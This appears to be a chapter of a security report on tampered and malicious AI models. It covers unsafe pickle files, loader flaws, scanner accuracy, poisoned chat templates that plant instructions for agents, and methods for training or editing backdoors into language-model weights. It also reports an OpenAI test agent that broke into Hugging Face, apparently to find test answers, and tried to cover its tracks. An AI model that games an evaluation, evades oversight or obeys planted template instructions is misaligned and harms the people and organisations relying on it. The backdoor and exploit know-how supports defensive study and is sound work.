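In a much larger study, *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) started with 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged as unsafe, according to a public database run by the company Protect AI. They searched for the models' names on GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) across 5,040 projects. Some of these mentions mean little. For example, the name that appeared most often belonged to a tiny model that Hugging Face made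 for testing software, and projects used it mainly in automated tests.

Nguyen and colleagues traced derived models through the labels on Hugging Face that name a model's parent. Only 136 of the flagged models (0.8%) had any labelled descendants. Together they had 419, which were downloaded 22,963 times. Medalpaca-7b, a medical language model, had 32 of these descendants. The true number of descendants is probably higher, because uploaders do not always name the parent.

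The database had also flagged 43 of the 419 descendants, or about 10%. This figure doesn't measure how often faults pass from parent to child, because a flagged child may have acquired its own fault and an unflagged child may never have been scanned. The scanner had flagged one text classifier, with more than 655,000 downloads and 24 descendants, because its file format can run code when someone opens the file. Only four of the descendants had moved to safetensors, a format designed to hold only numbers and descriptive data. The other 20 had kept the older format, and most of them had not been scanned.

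The database checks for files that can run hostile code, hidden changes to a network's design and unsafe operations while the model runs, but not for altered weights in an ordinary network. The study therefore measures how widely models spread after a public warning, but does not show how often people pass on altered weights. A flagged model has not necessarily been tampered with, as the test model from Hugging Face illustrates.

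The study offers evidence about recipients. Nguyen and colleagues took 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, left out test code, and traced what each program did with the name of the flagged model. They then searched for patterns that recurred across projects and found none that included a check on where the model came from or a step to make it safe. Some programs switched on an option that lets a repository's own code run during loading. The method would miss a rare check, or one that an organisation carried out before its program ran. The result still fits what happened with Network in Network nine years earlier, when a digest was available and no commenter mentioned that it was wrong.

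### What an attacker needs in three settings

The table compares a public file with two less open arrangements. It assumes that the hospital in the last column trained its model from scratch.

| | Public weights file | Model available only through its maker's service | Model that one hospital trained and keeps in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| To obtain the weights | A download | A break-in, or a job with the right access | A break-in, or a job with the right access |
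| To alter them | A suitable computer and some skill at training models | The same, plus permission or stolen credentials to change the maker's files | The same, plus permission or stolen credentials to change the hospital's files |
| To put the altered model into use | A convincing name, or control of the developer's account or the hub | Replacement of the version in service | Replacement of the version in service |
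| People at risk | Those who rely on the copy or on models derived from it | Potentially every customer | The hospital's patients |
| People who could discover the change from the file | Anyone with a sound original | The maker's staff | The hospital's staff |

A public model file is the easiest to obtain and alter, but tampering with a closed service has a larger immediate effect. An employee or a thief with stolen credentials could change the version in service and reach every customer at once, without inventing a false name. Berghoff and colleagues recommend staff checks partly because of this danger. Customers would have no file to compare, so they could notice the change only through the model's answers.

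The maker of a model may also be the attacker. Gu and colleagues described a customer who pays an outside company to train a network and accepts the result if it is accurate enough on a private set of test images. A dishonest company could return a network that passes the test but contains a backdoor. This attack does not depend on public weights.

Few hospitals fit the last column exactly. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model behind its own firewall takes on the risks of the public file and must also protect its new version from insiders. Even a hospital that trains from scratch usually relies on software frameworks written elsewhere, which Berghoff and colleagues warn may contain bugs or backdoors.

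### How public copies help defenders

Publishing a model also helps people find its faults. Hintersdorf and colleagues note that usually the company that made a closed model searches it for weaknesses, while anyone can examine an open one. Researchers can also use open models to test new attacks and defences. Hintersdorf and colleagues firmly believe that the benefits of publishing models outweigh the drawbacks, particularly for large language models and image generators, but their paper does not measure either.

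The simplest check that publication allows is to compare a file with the developer's copy, or with an earlier download if that copy disappears. This reveals a change to even one weight, so it works well against someone who passes off an altered file as the original. But it is of little use for derived models, because honest fine-tuning also changes the weights and the comparison doesn't show whether a change is harmful. Someone could therefore openly offer an "improved" version with a hidden fault, and the Comparison would be unlikely to expose it.

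These advantages also depend on people making the effort to check models, and the Caffe entry and the GitHub projects suggest that many users do not. A closed provider has fewer people who can inspect its model for tampering, but it can require them to do so and give them records that outsiders lack.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An attacker who controlled a hub could replace the file on the developer's own page, without needing a false name. Hugging Face was broken into in July 2026. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its data-processing machines, then collected credentials and moved into several internal server clusters. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services.

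noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the company's later reconstruction, which counted roughly 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. On the fourth day the agent was active in the internal network and the source control system, where a company keeps its program code. On the last day it took data out and tried to cover its tracks.

Hugging Face reported on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, the applications that users host on the site. It made a stronger claim about its own software packages, which it had "verified clean". In the disclosure, the company did not explain how it had checked the models or whether the stolen credentials would have let anyone change them. It was also still assessing the damage, and the reconstruction of 27 July added findings about customers' content, according to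 the blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The break-in is therefore evidence that an intruder can get deep inside a hub, but there is no evidence that this one altered a model.

The intruder's apparent aim may explain why. The agent came from OpenAI's test of its own models' hacking ability. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agent was trying to cheat, having inferred that the site might host the test's solutions. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later softened its wording about an answer key. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help check its understanding of what the models had done inside both companies' networks. If the agent wanted test solutions, it had little reason to change anyone's weights, so the outcome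 is weak evidence of what a saboteur with the same access could have done.

Anyone who had downloaded a model before 9 July could check it independently by comparing that copy with the one on the site afterwards. Popular models would have many such copies, but for some rarely downloaded models, no earlier copy may remain outside the hub.

Open weights also helped Hugging Face investigate the attack. The company first tried hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data in-house. Using AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the company finished in hours what it said would usually take days. It advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an attack. That vetting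 would need to include checking the model for tampering.

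## Model files that run hostile code when loaded

Vetting a downloaded model includes checking what its files do to the computer that opens them. Some model formats contain code as well as numbers, and the loading software runs that code. An attacker can therefore leave every weight unchanged and still steal passwords or take control of the machine. Accuracy tests don't protect against this, because the hostile code runs before the first test and the model may work perfectly.

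### How a pickle file rebuilds a model

While a Python program is using a model, the model exists in the computer's memory as an object: tables of weights, together with settings and links to the functions that use them. Pickle, a Python file format, saves the object as a list of instructions for building it again. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, describe how Python follows such a list. For a table of weights, the steps are roughly these:

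1. Find a named function in the software on the computer, in this case one that builds tables of numbers.
2. Collect the values the function needs, such as the table's dimensions.
3. Call the function with those values.
4. Attach the resulting table to the model and go on to the next instruction.

The format does not restrict the first step to functions that build models. An attacker can add an instruction that names a function for sending commands to the operating system, and Python will then run the attacker's command. The other instructions can still rebuild the model correctly, so the user may notice nothing.

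PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks, adopted pickle as its official format in 2018. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Art of Hide and Seek* that developers accepted the known risk because pickle stores complicated objects compactly and conveniently, and that most models still used it. Qin and colleagues found a much smaller share among newer models. They examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month, and 929 of them (9.3%) contained pickle files. These included models from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, and the most popular pickle file had 7.2 million downloads a month. The study left out older repositories, which may use pickle more often.

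A loader can block dangerous instructions. PyTorch's weights-only mode, for example, accepts only tables of numbers and a few simple types of value. But some harmless models need more than such restrictions allow. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall, a research tool that also restricts what a pickle file may call, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models. Users who run into such a failure may be tempted to turn the restriction off.

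### Custom code and chat templates

Hugging Face's transformers library runs a repository's custom Python code only if the user turns on an option to trust it. The code can then do anything the user's own programs can do. Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 online discussions of this option and a similar one for PyTorch Hub, and found that many users thought it only let the library read descriptive information.

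Siddiq and colleagues also counted the repositories with custom loading code on five hubs. Hugging Face had 36,697 (1.7% of its repositories), OpenCSG had 6,165 out of 192,556 (3.2%) and ModelScope had 3,193 out of 68,736 (4.6%). All 16 repositories on OpenMMLab and all 26 on PyTorch Hub had such code. For the three large hubs, they relied on labels and file names, so the totals may include some models that load without running their custom code.

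The repositories contained 128,487 Python files, of which 67,009 could run during loading. Siddiq and colleagues checked those files with three programs that look for weak code. On Hugging Face, the programs flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the repositories with custom code. Most of the findings were minor. One program, Bandit, produced findings of which 78% concerned a statement that programmers use to check their assumptions. A separate search for signatures of known malware matched 7.0% of the repositories, but 83% of the matches were for a signature that identifies a 3D graphics format. The study therefore shows how much unreviewed code people run when they load models, and that much of it is careless, but it found no clear evidence of malware.

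Bandit reported 4,415 places on Hugging Face where code downloaded further material without checking its integrity, a weakness that bears directly on tampering. Anyone who reviewed such a repository would also have to review the downloaded material, which could change after the review.

None of the five hubs isolates custom code from the rest of the user's computer. OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution before accepting it, and Hugging Face scans uploads automatically. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented scanning on the other hubs.

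A chat template can do harm without running a program. It arranges the user's messages and any standing instructions into the form a conversational model expects. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* explains that GGUF, a common format for running language models on personal computers, can hold the template in the same file as the weights. Someone who edits the template can add a hidden instruction to every conversation, and the model may follow it even though its weights are unchanged. The harm occurs when a person acts on the model's answer or an AI agent with access to the computer carries it out.

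### What safetensors removes

A safetensors file holds only numbers and descriptive data, with no instructions for calling functions, so opening one cannot start a program as opening a pickle file can. But a model also needs software to arrange and use the weights. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that with weights-only formats, users must instead trust that software. If it comes from an unverified source, they face the same risk of running hostile code.

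| Part of the repository | What an attacker could use it for | When it takes effect | Does storing the weights in safetensors prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights saved with pickle | Calling functions unrelated to the model | During loading | Yes |
| Custom Python code | Anything the user's own programs can do | During loading, if the user allows it | No |
| Configuration file | Making a flawed loader call the wrong function | During loading | No |
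| Chat template | Adding hidden instructions to conversations | When someone chats with the model | No |
| Start-up script | Anything the user's own programs can do | When the user runs the script | No |

A hospital that chooses a safetensors model but lets the model's custom code run therefore gains little protection if that code is hostile. The format also doesn't stop an attacker from training hidden behaviour into the weights.

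### Flaws in loaders that promised security

A configuration file can have the same effect as a hostile pickle file, even though it contains text rather than a program. A typical one lists the layers of a network, and the loader turns each name into working software. The attack is possible if the loader also accepts names that have nothing to do with layers.

Digregorio and colleagues found this fault in Keras, a popular framework for building neural networks. They first compared the documentation of five frameworks and five hubs. They then studied the source code of Keras's "safe mode" and of Skops, a format for models made with the scikit-learn library. Both are meant to load complete models securely. They found three previously unknown flaws in each, and all six allowed a model file to run code of the attacker's choice.

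In one case, Keras silently ignored a user's request for safe mode when opening a file in an older format. Skops asks users to approve any unfamiliar components before it loads them, but two of its flaws meant that the components it checked could differ from the ones it used, so a user could have approved something harmless and still have run the attacker's code.

The developers of Keras and Skops have fixed all six flaws, and Digregorio and colleagues did not report any attacks that used them. But the fixes protect only people who install them, and versions of Keras from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer releases. Google's security team at first declined to act on the flaw in the older format, saying safe mode was not reliable enough to count as a security boundary. It told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

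Users trusted safe mode more than Google's security team did. Digregorio and colleagues showed short pieces of loading code to 53 people who had loaded or shared models. Average comfort rose from 4.5 out of 10 with safe mode off to 7.8 with it on, and the number who worried about hostile code fell from 44 to 8. Thirty-nine of the 53 said that using a hub that scans its files, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable. The researchers recruited this small sample through social media and direct contacts, so the exact figures may not hold for other users.

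### How scanners judge a pickle file

A scanner examines a file without loading it. Most pickle scanners compare the functions named in the file's instructions with a list prepared in advance. According to Liu and colleagues, a scanner with an allowlist accepts only functions that its makers consider safe, and it raises many false alarms because frameworks keep adding legitimate functions that are not yet listed. A scanner with a denylist flags functions known to be dangerous but misses dangerous ones that nobody has listed. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two lists and leaves users to judge any function on neither. Liu and colleagues doubt that most users know enough to do so.

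The name of a function is weak evidence that a file is malicious, since harmless files can call the same one. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the pickle files in Qin and colleagues' survey "unsafe", but the researchers inspected them all and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used a suspicious function for an ordinary purpose. Another 2,998 files, about a third of those with a scan result, were labelled "caution".

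Qin and colleagues built DITTO, a scanner that considers how a file uses each function. It simulates the file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, and records the steps connected with any suspicious function. A language model then assesses from this record whether the steps serve to rebuild the model stored in the file. The researchers compared DITTO with three existing scanners on 959 harmless files and 92 hostile ones.

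| Scanner | Files it managed to scan | Harmless files it flagged | Hostile files it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns cover only the files that each scanner could scan, which makes the existing scanners look better than they were. PickleScan's miss rate of 0% leaves out at least seven hostile files that it could not process. ModelScan missed seven hostile files, and its miss rate of 8.4% implies that it scanned about 83 of the 92 and failed on the other nine. If a hospital used ModelScan and treated a failed scan as a pass, it would let through about 16 of the 92 hostile files, or 17%.

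DITTO's results also call for some caution because its makers chose the test files and included two attacks they had devised themselves. Its accuracy also depends on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano in place of the usual model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 hostile files, all of them simple demonstrations of an attack rather than attempts to do damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes.

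False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 files in 10,000 are hostile, a far lower share than in the test. The two scanners that missed nothing they scanned would then raise the following numbers of false alarms:

PickleScan: 28.7% × 9,990 ≈ 2,867

DITTO: 0.7% × 9,990 ≈ 70

Even with DITTO, seven out of eight warnings would be false. With PickleScan, a hospital's staff would have to check nearly 3,000 warnings to find ten real attacks, and they might well stop checking.

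### Gaps that testers looked for on purpose

Liu and colleagues searched for weaknesses in four scanners and built hostile files to exploit them. They identified 133 functions that attackers could use, and the best scanner missed 89% of them. They also found 22 routes by which five software libraries load pickle data, and 19 of these escaped every scanner.

These rates are much worse than those in the table because Liu and colleagues looked for cases that the scanners would not recognise, whereas most of the hostile files in Qin and colleagues' test came from collections that earlier researchers had assembled. Liu and colleagues' figures are a better guide to the danger from an attacker who studies the scanners first. They reported the gaps to the companies and developers concerned, who may have fixed some of them since.

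Digregorio and colleagues tested the labels that Hugging Face shows users. Four scanners examine each upload, and the site displays the most severe verdict. With the company's permission, the researchers uploaded seven hostile files and four harmless ones, several weeks after details of the flaws in Keras and Skops had become public. Hugging Face labelled four of the hostile files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never gave the seventh a final label. It also labelled two of the harmless files "Unsafe". The two hostile files labelled "Safe" were in the Skops format, which none of the four scanners supported. Their label meant only that no scanner had flagged them, but a user would naturally assume that a scanner had checked them.

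### Attacks on Hugging Face users

Hostile models have appeared on Hugging Face for years. l33tdawg (2024), in *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, reports that the security company JFrog found roughly 100 models that performed hidden actions when loaded. Most appeared to be harmless trials by researchers or curious users. Digregorio and colleagues cite later monitoring that found 91 malicious models on the site in three months.

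In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face whose pickle instructions opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere run commands on the victim's computer. According to PointGuard AI's *Malicious ML Models Discovered on Hugging Face*, the attackers had got the files past the site's pickle scanner. The discovery alone does not establish that anyone loaded either model.

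A similar file appeared in March 2026. Ali, in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, describes a repository that supposedly held a language model but contained no real weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. Its size would have exposed it, since even a two-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes. In May, Ali reported another hostile model in *Malicious ML Model Report* (2026). Hugging Face had flagged that one as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

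The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which had about 244,000 recorded downloads in May 2026, relied on persuading users to run a script. The real Privacy Filter finds and removes personal information in text, which hospitals often need to do. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the attackers copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added the script, which installed the password-stealing software. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the page told users to run it to set up the model. Downloading the files was therefore not enough to infect a computer, and the attack did not need a flaw in pickle or in any loader.

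The repository topped Hugging Face's list of trending models and received 667 likes. In the first version of its report, HiddenLayer called the downloads "likely artificially inflated". According to Хакер's *Фальшивый репозиторий OpenAI в Hugging Face занял первое место в рейтинге* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers believed that automated accounts had supplied many of the likes, and the true scale of the campaign was unclear. The number of people who ran the script on a Windows computer is unknown and cannot be worked out from the number of downloads.

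HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar script. Several had names suggesting they were versions of well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, so someone looking for an ordinary derived model could have come across one.

In November 2026, a researcher named Düzgün reported five malicious repositories after scanning 3.27 million on Hugging Face. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a Hong Kong report by 黃, credits the scan to a security research group called Malspark. Two of the models came from one account and offered "uncensored" chat, meaning they would not refuse requests. Their GGUF files contained a Windows program outside the weights, where the software that runs the model ignores it. The attackers later changed the chat template so that every answer began with a command. A user who copied and ran the command started the hidden program, which could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes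 and take webcam pictures.

Accounts of the attack disagree about how much the user had to do. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a Japanese summary, says the malware ran as soon as an application loaded the new template. The more detailed Russian report, *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), says that chatting with the model did not infect the computer because the user had to run the command, and the Hong Kong report agrees. Their version is more plausible, since a chat template is meant to arrange text.

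The other three repositories targeted AI agents that can operate a computer. Their templates contained instructions for the agent to download and run a script from the internet. An agent that did not have to ask for permission could do this without any action by the user. Düzgün could not find out what the script contained.

The five repositories had recorded 2,428 downloads by 27 November and 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed them two days later. These totals overstate the number of people at risk. The two "uncensored" models went online on 14 and 16 November, but the attackers did not change the template until 26 November. Anyone who downloaded a copy before then and never updated it would not have received the command. Those who did receive it would have started the program only if they ran the command, and neither of the detailed reports gives the number who did.

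Because of the delay, a hospital that tested one of these models on 20 November would have seen ordinary answers, and the hostile template would have arrived later as an update. Staying on the version it had tested would have kept the new template out. According to the Japanese summary, the program hidden in the file was there from the first upload, so it would still have been on the hospital's computer, but the Hong Kong report describes the early files as clean. Düzgün has since released GGUF Radar, a free tool that looks for hidden programs and suspicious templates without running the model, and can make a cleaned copy that keeps the original weights.

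## Backdoors written into the weights

Removing a hidden program from a model file does not change the weights, so a cleaned copy still contains any backdoor trained into them. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) points out that a model that is safe to load can still be dangerous to run.

When its trigger appears, a backdoored model might produce a wrong label, faulty code or, if it can operate software, a harmful command.

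### The attacker's objective

Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong a model's answers are. For a classifier, the usual loss on one example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so the loss is largest when the model is confidently wrong.

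Someone who wants to plant a backdoor can start with a sound model and train it on a sum of two losses:

total loss = loss on ordinary inputs + λ × loss on triggered inputs

The loss on ordinary inputs is an average over normal examples paired with their correct answers. Keeping it low preserves the model's usefulness. To calculate the loss on triggered inputs, the attacker adds the trigger to a set of examples and pairs each one with the output the attacker wants. This loss is low when the model reliably gives that output after seeing the trigger. λ (lambda) sets the balance between the two losses. If λ is too small, the model barely learns the trigger, but if it is too large, the model may get worse at its ordinary work or start to give the attacker's output when there is no trigger.

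The training program then adjusts the weights to make the total as small as possible. It can usually reduce both losses at once because ordinary examples do not contain the trigger, so the two goals rarely conflict. The network learns the trigger the same way it learns any other pattern.

Some attackers add further terms to make the change harder to notice. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, penalised large changes to the weights and any shift from the original model's probabilities on ordinary inputs, even if the model's preferred answer stayed the same. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, added a penalty for making the attacker's output more likely when the trigger was absent.

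### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two measures describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker chose.

An invented example shows how far apart they can be. A hospital uses a downloaded model to sort referral letters into urgent and routine. Someone has altered the model so that a certain odd phrase makes it answer "routine". A tester who knew the phrase could compare the altered model with the original and might get these results:

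| Illustrative test | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters sorted correctly | 940 of 1,000 | 937 of 1,000 |
| Urgent letters containing the phrase that the model calls routine | 10 of 200 | 192 of 200 |

Clean accuracy falls from 94.0% to 93.7%. On a sample of 1,000 letters, chance typically moves the score by about three quarters of a percentage point, so the hospital could not tell from this test that anything was wrong. The attack success rate is 192 / 200, or 96%. The original model also calls 5% of these urgent letters routine by mistake, and the backdoor accounts for the rest. The tester leaves out routine letters because the model would call most of them routine anyway, which would inflate the attack success rate.

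Measuring overall accuracy in daily use would reveal no more than the test did. If one letter in 10,000 contained the phrase, even a backdoor that worked every time would lower accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

Researchers often report a third figure, the rate at which the attacker's output appears without the trigger. Attackers want this rate close to zero because an accidental activation could expose them. With language models there may be no single correct answer, so researchers replace clean accuracy with benchmark scores or a measure of how far the model's probabilities have shifted. Studies also define success differently, so their success rates cannot be used to tell which attack is stronger. Zeng and colleagues counted a success only if the model predicted every piece of a command, whereas Fogel and colleagues, in their largest experiment, counted harmful answers that another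 AI model judged to be genuine.

### From image classifiers to software agents

Gu and colleagues described this kind of attack in *BadNets* in 2017. Their traffic-sign network kept part of its backdoor when they retrained it for another country's signs. Kurita and colleagues applied the idea to pre-trained language models in 2020. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kurita's team showed poisoned weights could keep their effect after recipients fine-tuned the model for their own tasks.

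In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove hidden behaviour from language models. They trained the models to behave differently in response to triggers such as the year stated in the prompt. The behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour and then train the model to avoid it. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

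Much of the work from 2026 concerns agents, which are language models connected to tools that can run programs, change files or send messages. A backdoored agent can output a command that other software carries out immediately.

The evidence varies in quality. Kurita and colleagues' paper passed peer review, as did *BadEdit* (2024), which planted backdoors by editing a language model's weights. The 2026 studies by Zeng, Fogel, Haryati and their co-authors are preprints from company researchers. They describe their methods and measurements but may not have been peer reviewed. Other results from 2026 are demonstrations by companies or individuals, and some include little detail beyond the fact that the attack worked.

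### Three ways to alter a published model

An attacker who has downloaded a clean model can train it further on poisoned examples, edit selected weights directly, or leave the model unchanged and make an adapter for the recipient to load with it.

| | Further training | Direct editing | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker prepares | Examples with and without the trigger | Knowledge of which weights to change, and usually some examples | Examples with and without the trigger |
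| Computing | Enough to train the model, often on a rented GPU | Enough to run the model, with little or no training | Less than full training; one workstation can be enough |
| What changes | Potentially every weight | A small, chosen part of the weights | Nothing in the original model |
| What the recipient has to load | The altered model | The altered model | The adapter with a sound model, or a copy in which someone has merged the two |

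These methods overlap in practice. An attacker can train only one part of a model on poisoned examples, or train an adapter and then merge it into the weights, so that the recipient sees an ordinary complete model.

### Further training on poisoned examples

The smallest reported set of poisoned examples contained ten and came from Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. Digital Trends, citing The Register, reports that she first fine-tuned a model to swap one JavaScript coding convention for another even when told not to. She then used the ten examples to make the model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The process cost under $100 and took about an hour, and she found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

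Digital Trends does not name the model, give a success rate or describe a trigger. If the model wrote unsafe code for everyone, it was badly damaged rather than backdoored in the strict sense, and ordinary tests of its code might have exposed the problem. The test is good evidence that a few examples can change a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence of how well someone could hide the change.

The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to train a backdoor with a trigger into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model of about seven billion parameters. Help Net Security reports that the company ran the altered model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's tool for letting a model work on a programmer's files, and that the model leaked the project's credentials when the trigger appeared. The company's researchers wrote of such a backdoor that "almost nothing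 you run today would notice". Haryati and Zychlinski add that the training cost under $50 and that ProjectDiscovery reported 100% activation with the trigger and none on clean prompts. Neither account gives the number of prompts behind those percentages, so it is hard to judge how reliable the backdoor was.

A backdoor's trigger can be a concept instead of a particular phrase. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher put the same backdoor into five open-weight models with one small fine-tune for each. The models had to recognise the trigger concept from many small cues in the text. Such triggers are harder to train because the model may learn the wrong cue, but they leave no fixed string to search for. The researcher reports the same outcome in every model they validated.

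Researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo used input length as the trigger in an attack called MetaBackdoor. According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026), as few as 90 poisoned examples could plant the backdoor. A long conversation could then set it off without anyone typing anything unusual. In one demonstration, once the conversation was long enough, the model tried to email it to someone else in 75% of trials. This attacker only needed to slip examples into a developer's fine-tuning data, and the developer's own training would plant the backdoor.

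Poisoning the original training data can also plant a backdoor, without anyone altering a published file. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

### Direct editing of selected weights

Further training can change weights throughout a model, but a backdoor may require changing very few of them. The blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a nearly identical copy of a Qwen coding model in which the author modified only the first layer. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft went much further with a method they call Lazarus.

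Each neuron in the part of the model that Zeng and colleagues edited has some weights that determine when it becomes active and others that determine which pieces of text it then makes more likely. Switching off some of these neurons hardly changes the model's predictions on normal inputs. They found such neurons near the end of the network and changed the weights of a few. Each edited neuron stays almost inactive until the trigger has appeared and the model has produced the preceding pieces of the attacker's command, then makes the next piece the most likely output. The attack needs about one neuron for each piece of text in the command, and the command can be short because it can fetch a longer program from elsewhere.

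In tests on two of the models, the number of examples affected the attack. Neither model produced the attacker's command without the trigger in these tests.

| Model | Neurons edited | Examples used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The layer that they edited in Nemotron, a model from Nvidia, has more than 12,000 neurons. Each neuron has three lists of weights. If each list holds 4,096 numbers, a common length for a model of this size, the seven edited neurons contain:

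7 × 3 × 4,096 = 86,016 weights

That is about 0.001% of eight billion. Zeng and colleagues call the larger models "equally vulnerable", but the table does not support this for Qwen. The attack on Qwen failed about half the time with 23 examples and one time in six with a hundred times as many.

An attacker can calculate the new weights directly, without training the model, but the results in the table come from a version that Zeng and colleagues refined with a few hundred training steps on the edited neurons alone. The success rates are for predictions on recorded agent sessions, and a command works only if it has the exact format the agent software expects. When the researchers tried one altered model with a format they had not used to set the weights, it produced the exact action only 40% of the time.

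The central idea for the method came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in February 2026. An attacker might therefore get help with the most specialised part of the work, though the Microsoft team then spent months developing and testing it.

BadEngram, by Fogel and colleagues at Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, plants a backdoor by changing only a component called gated memory. This component, found in some recent language models, uses short runs of text to look up learned values in a large table. A gate, which is a number calculated from the context, then determines how strongly those values influence the rest of the model. The attack poisons the component by training it on examples with and without the backdoor's trigger.

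The researchers first worked with a very small model of 14.2 million parameters that chose among five tools. The trigger produced the attacker's choice 96.6% of the time, compared with 0.1% for matching inputs without it, and clean accuracy was 99.6%. To check whether the backdoor worked through the memory, they replaced the values retrieved by the altered model with those from the original, and the success rate fell to 0.15%. When they moved the altered memory's outputs into the original model, the success rate returned to 96.6%. These checks are stronger evidence about the mechanism than a high success rate alone.

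In the second experiment, Fogel and colleagues tried to make Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion parameters, answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. They changed 32.8 million parameters, or 0.019% of the total. (Help Net Security attributes this figure to the small controlled experiment, but the preprint gives it for the large model.) They trained a separate altered copy for each of two standard sets of harmful requests. On 115 requests from HarmBench, the altered copy complied 47.8% of the time with the trigger and 0.9% without it. On 50 requests from AdvBench, the figures were 64.0% and 0%. The original model complied with at most 3.5% of the requests in either set, with or without the trigger.

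One altered copy also answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The attack was clearly less reliable in the large model than in the small one, but one success in two attempts may be enough for someone who can ask again.

Fogel and colleagues had less success at keeping the backdoor dormant when they attached a similar memory component to an older DeepSeek model. The success rate reached 79.5% with the trigger, but the model also complied with 23.9% of harmful requests without it, which a tester would almost certainly notice. The method therefore does not hide the backdoor well in every model.

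### An adapter on a sound model

In the common type of adapter called LoRA, each affected table of weights W stays fixed, and the software adds the product of two much smaller tables, A and B, when it runs the model:

W′ = W + BA

For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 32 uses one table of 4,096 by 32 and another of 32 by 4,096. Together they hold 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% of the 16.8 million in the original table. The attacker trains only these extra numbers. The base model stays identical to the developer's copy, so a recipient would have to examine the adapter to find anything wrong.

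Haryati and Zychlinski, of the security company JFrog, made an adapter of this rank for Qwen3-8B, a model of about eight billion parameters. The training used 1,847 examples and took roughly three hours on a single Apple computer. The adapter made the model send a secret from the computer's settings to an outside server at the start of a conversation, then answer the user's question normally. All the secrets in the experiment were fake.

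The presence of a tool for running commands triggered the backdoor, so the attacker did not have to wait for a special word. Anyone who tried the model as a plain chatbot would see only normal behaviour, but the backdoor would activate the first time someone used the model as an agent.

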